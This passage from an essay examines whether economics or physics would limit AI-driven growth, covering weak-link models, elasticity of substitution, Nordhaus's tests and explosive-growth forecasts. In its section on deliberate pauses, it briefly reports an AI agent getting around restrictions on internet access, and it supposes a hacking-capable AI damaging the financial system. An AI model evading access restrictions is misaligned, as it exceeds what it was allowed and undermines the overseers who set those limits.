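The brain-size comparison also underestimates the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Greenblatt assumes that a brain 12 percent larger goes with an IQ 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in size is about twenty such steps, which gives his upper figure of six standard deviations. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, or nearly ten steps down, which would imply an IQ of about 56. But people with that IQ can usually talk, unlike chimpanzees. The relationship therefore misses most of the gap in ability across a threefold difference in size, presumably because the two brains also differ in design.

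The same conversion stops making sense over 30 orders of magnitude. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the gain would be 36 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10^283 is that far above the average, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Forethought's method instead gives ten GPT-sized jumps, but its examples are the two jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Neither conversion accounts for limits from exhaustive search, chaos or missing data.

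We can find out whether these relationships continue only by building more powerful systems. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so even if that pace held, observing the next 30 orders of magnitude would take three decades.

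## Would economics stop the growth before physics does?

By Forethought's estimates, effective compute could grow by about 32 more orders of magnitude if AI eventually has all the Sun's energy. Many economists expect growth to slow long before that, because output depends heavily on the inputs that are hardest to improve, which they call weak links.

### The weak-link argument

Suppose an economy needs two inputs, thinking and physical work, and 90 percent of spending goes to thinking at the start. AI can supply thinking in any quantity, while the amount of physical work stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, so that neither input can easily replace the other, output is

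Y = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/B)

where A is the quantity of thinking and B the quantity of physical work, both starting at 1. As A grows without limit, the term 0.9/A disappears and output approaches 1/0.1, or 10. Unlimited thinking makes this economy only ten times richer.

| Quantity of thinking | Output | Share of spending on thinking | Total spending on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
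| 10 | 5.3 | 47% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The falling share in the third column is an example of Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. As an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and spending shifts to whatever is still expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the example of farming, which feeds more people than ever while its share of the economy falls towards zero.

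Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks beforehand. The result depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Greatest possible gain when s is 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times |
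| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | A billion times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 500, and further increases keep raising it. Above 1, the economy could run without physical work.

A starting share of 90 percent is generous. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work a computer could do accounts for about a third of American output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by only 19 percent (they give 18). Software accounts for about 2 percent of output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2 percent at a σ of 0.5.

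The evidence on σ is too weak to support any one of these figures. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. In the worked case, that range would put the limit anywhere between 7 times and 5 million times the starting output. Capital and labour are also broad categories, and the elasticity between individual tasks may differ.

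### When machines take over the remaining tasks

The limit of ten applies if a tenth of the economy never changes. At a σ of 0.5, the limit rises to 100 if only a hundredth stays unchanged and to 1,000 if only a thousandth does, and it disappears if machines take over everything. The last tasks are therefore the most valuable to automate. If machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end.

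The limit also holds only if nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Binder, let displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. If each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers, and they can do the work, the limit rises from 10 to 100.

Automation can also continue forever without an explosion. In one example, Aghion and colleagues suppose that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. If the fraction is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, output grows by about 2 percent a year, much as it does now. People do less and less of the work but still receive about two-thirds of all income, because their tasks are scarce and essential.

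According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and colleagues found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a simpler model of theirs that behaves like the software loop. Growth accelerates if the returns to improvement are high enough. If the returns are too low, growth slows towards zero, though capability may still have no ceiling.

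Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys the range of outcomes in standard models. AI could reduce growth, raise it permanently to a new steady rate, make it accelerate forever, or send output to infinity by a definite date. All four are mathematically possible, so we need evidence to choose between them.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that an explosion was already under way. He divided the economy into information and "stuff", such as labour, energy and natural resources. If producers can easily substitute information for stuff, rapid progress in computing could make growth accelerate without limit. If neither producers nor consumers can do so easily, better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy.

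The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, so Nordhaus could check how spending responded to cheaper information. He also examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Spending generally shifted away from the categories whose prices fell fastest, as the weak-link argument predicts. A shift toward those categories would have shown only that growth could speed up, because unlimited growth in his model requires that producers can easily substitute one input for another.

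He based his main tests on a simulation with a constant workforce, capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reports that he derived six predictions from the simulation and that the data contradicted four. For example, productivity growth should have been accelerating but was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the tests. The post says he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

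Another test is whether capital's share of income is approaching 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti put that share in American business at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100 percent in about 150 more years.

These tests are good evidence that no economic explosion had begun when Nordhaus did his work, but much weaker evidence about what full automation would do, because the early signs may be invisible. In one set of simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth eventually explodes under full automation and stagnates under incomplete automation, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

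### The case that growth could still explode

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. They give three reasons to expect it if AI can do nearly all human work:

- Doubling research effort has raised American productivity by about 0.32 of a doubling. If doubling all the machines and AI workers also raises output by more than 0.68 of a doubling, the two effects add up to more than one, and growth accelerates.
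- AI workers may be cheap enough to multiply quickly. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 2023 prices, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that computing for one would cost about $15,000. Growth could then exceed 30 percent a year if the economy saved about a fifth of its output.
- Even a single large jump in output, such as the hundredfold gain above, would count as explosive if it happened within a decade or two.

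The second argument depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the cost would be $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in roughly eight years. They left out the cost of robots.

They considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They thought that if AI could do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not. Several objections share a cause, because many bottlenecks become serious at once if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Together, the objections therefore lower the odds of explosive growth more than any one of them does,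 but less than they would if they were unrelated.

Explosive growth in this sense implies little about very large minds, as their estimates of physical resources show. They estimated that land for building could expand about a hundredfold and energy use on Earth about a thousandfold. A hundredfold expansion allows about 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year, which easily meets their definition. But if energy use grew in proportion to output, it would reach only 2 × 10^15 W, a fifth of Type I.

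### Forecasts from 2026

Jones and Tonetti based their forecasts on American economic history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened.

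Their model includes feedback, since automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

| Assumption | Growth in income per person | Longer-term result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have across private business | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Income 13 percent above its old trend in 2060 |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 | Infinite income shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

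As in Roodman's model, the infinite income only marks the point where the model breaks down. The more useful result is that automating the last weak links still takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, even though every machine in it improves like a computer.

Both forecasts depend on uncertain estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also relied partly on introspection when they assumed that people improve by 0.5 percent a year.

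Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' belief in weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects instead to how slowly growth rises in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. It reports their fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040, somewhat above the figure in their March draft, and predicts at least 30 percent on the grounds that automation will come earlier. This disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, so historical data on σ cannot settle it.

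Some recent models are more favourable to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti list 2025 work by Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues among the papers that highlight this possibility. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come only after machines have replaced the vast majority of the weak links. His argument is therefore more about when growth speeds up than about the level it finally reaches. Full automation would remove the human weak links, but energy, materials and space would remain scarce.

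### Who would pay for so much thinking?

A star's energy output would support 3.8 × 10^22 brain-equivalents at today's efficiency. If only 1 percent of it went to computers, each person now alive could have about 47 billion brain-equivalents, but someone would need a reason to build that many.

In the worked case, total spending on thinking rises until the quantity of thinking reaches nine times its starting level, then falls. If the quantity grew about 2 × 10^13 times, the ratio of the Sun's power output to humanity's power supply, while physical work stayed fixed, spending on thinking would fall to five trillionths of the starting output. With world output at about $110 trillion, that is roughly $500 a year, too little for any investor to build a Dyson swarm. The result would be very different if robots, laboratories and energy grew along with thinking, because each would make the others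 more useful.

Society's allocation of energy to other uses currently limits computing more than the total energy supply does. Data centres use about 0.24 percent of the world's primary energy, and Sharma cites a projection that their electricity use will more than double by 2030, to about half a percent of today's primary energy. That could change if computing became valuable enough to outbid other uses.

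Growth might also stop because people have all they want. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within about a century technology would meet people's economic needs, and they would have to work out how to fill their leisure. Nordhaus, writing near the end of that century, saw no sign of this happening. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore stay strong for years, but ten times humanity's power use is only 2 × 10^14 W, or a K of 0.83. To reach Type I, people would have to want much more than wealthy Americans have now.

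We can estimate how much declining wants would slow growth. In the standard model of saving, the growth rate people choose is

g = (r − d) / η

where r is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow, d is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2. With r at 0.59 a year, d at 0.1 and η at 1.5, growth is 0.33 a year and output doubles in about two years. If η were 5, output would double every seven years, and the 44 doublings to the Sun's full output would take about 300 years. Gradually weaker wants would delay growth in this model without stopping it. Growth for consumers' sake would stop if people reached a point where more consumption had no value to them at all.

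Competition could keep investment going even then. In a fully automated economy, mines can sell to steelworks, steelworks to machine builders and machine builders to mines, with almost no consumer goods being made. The owners only have to want more machines, and rivalry gives them a reason to. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's output, and military power depends on that output.

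Two rivals could keep doubling their computing power long after either had enough for any other purpose, because the value of thinking to each depends on how much the other side does. In Andy Jones's Hex experiments, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The race would end if one side won, if both reached perfect play, or if they agreed to limits that each could verify.

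AI systems might also become consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if they owned property, they could spend money on things they wanted. Each new mind would then add to demand as well as supply, so human wants would no longer limit total demand. Whether that happens depends on law as much as on technology. Erdil and Besiroglu add that even if human preferences held back measured output, energy use and chip production could still explode.

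### Can value grow without more matter?

Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a former co-head of Open Philanthropy, have both argued that present growth cannot last, because even ordinary rates compound to absurd totals. Output that grows 2 percent a year for 8,200 years ends up about 3 × 10^70 times larger. The galaxy contains at most about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, since nothing leaving Earth now could travel more than 8,200 light years in that time and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. If output doubled every year, it would grow by the same factor in 234 years.

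Economic value can grow without using more matter. A better song or a faster algorithm is worth more than the old one but uses no more atoms, so the number of atoms alone does not set a maximum for economic output. This is a fair objection to any calculation that assumes a fixed amount of matter per dollar.

But the reply works only if people can substitute ideas for matter indefinitely. If σ between the two is at least 1, better ideas can raise output forever with a fixed supply of matter. If σ is below 1, output reaches a ceiling and nearly all spending goes to matter, just as it went to physical work in the worked case. For essential goods, σ is probably below 1. If the energy supply stayed fixed while its share of spending fell towards zero, one person of ordinary means could eventually buy all of it. But everyone else needs energy to live, so they would bid the price up long before that.

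There may also be a limit to how much better a life can get. Someone who thought a future life was 10^30 times as valuable as their present one should be willing to trade their present life for a one in 10^30 chance of the future one. Hardly anyone would. But this bet is about how much people value their lives, and measured output can rise without making people better off in proportion.

The reply is a weaker argument for continued growth of minds than for continued growth of output. Better software can get more thought from the same computer, but any computer that erases bits must use energy for each bit it erases. A civilisation could keep getting richer indefinitely, by some measure of value, while the amount it could think stayed the same.

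### Limits set by choice

People could also decide to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. That same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development.

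These pauses were brief and mostly voluntary, so they are weak evidence on whether anyone could hold back AI for decades. They do show that developers will sometimes give up speed for safety even under strong competition. A growth model that leaves out such decisions gives an upper bound on the pace, given its other assumptions. A temporary pause only delays the later stages, but a permanent rule could set a ceiling. For example, limiting computing to 1 percent of a Type I civilisation's power would allow ten billion brain-equivalents at today's efficiency but would rule out a star-sized mind.

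Weak links may strengthen the case for caution. Charles Jones argues that they delay AI's benefits but could make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that excelled at hacking could badly damage the financial system well before AI in general had made anyone much richer.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, where agreements have slowed the spread without stopping it. They also cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers defeated these restrictions, and England repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect training runs above about 10^27 FLOP to be large enough to police for some time, but better algorithms would gradually let smaller and less visible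 computers do the same work.

That problem is much smaller for the largest projects. With better algorithms, someone can hide a human-level AI among ordinary computers, but nobody could hide the dismantling of Mercury or the heat from a Type I economy. Governments that wanted to prevent a star-sized mind would probably see its construction begin. Whether they could stop it would depend on how far ahead the builders were. If industrial output doubles every year, a ten-year lead means about a thousand times the output.
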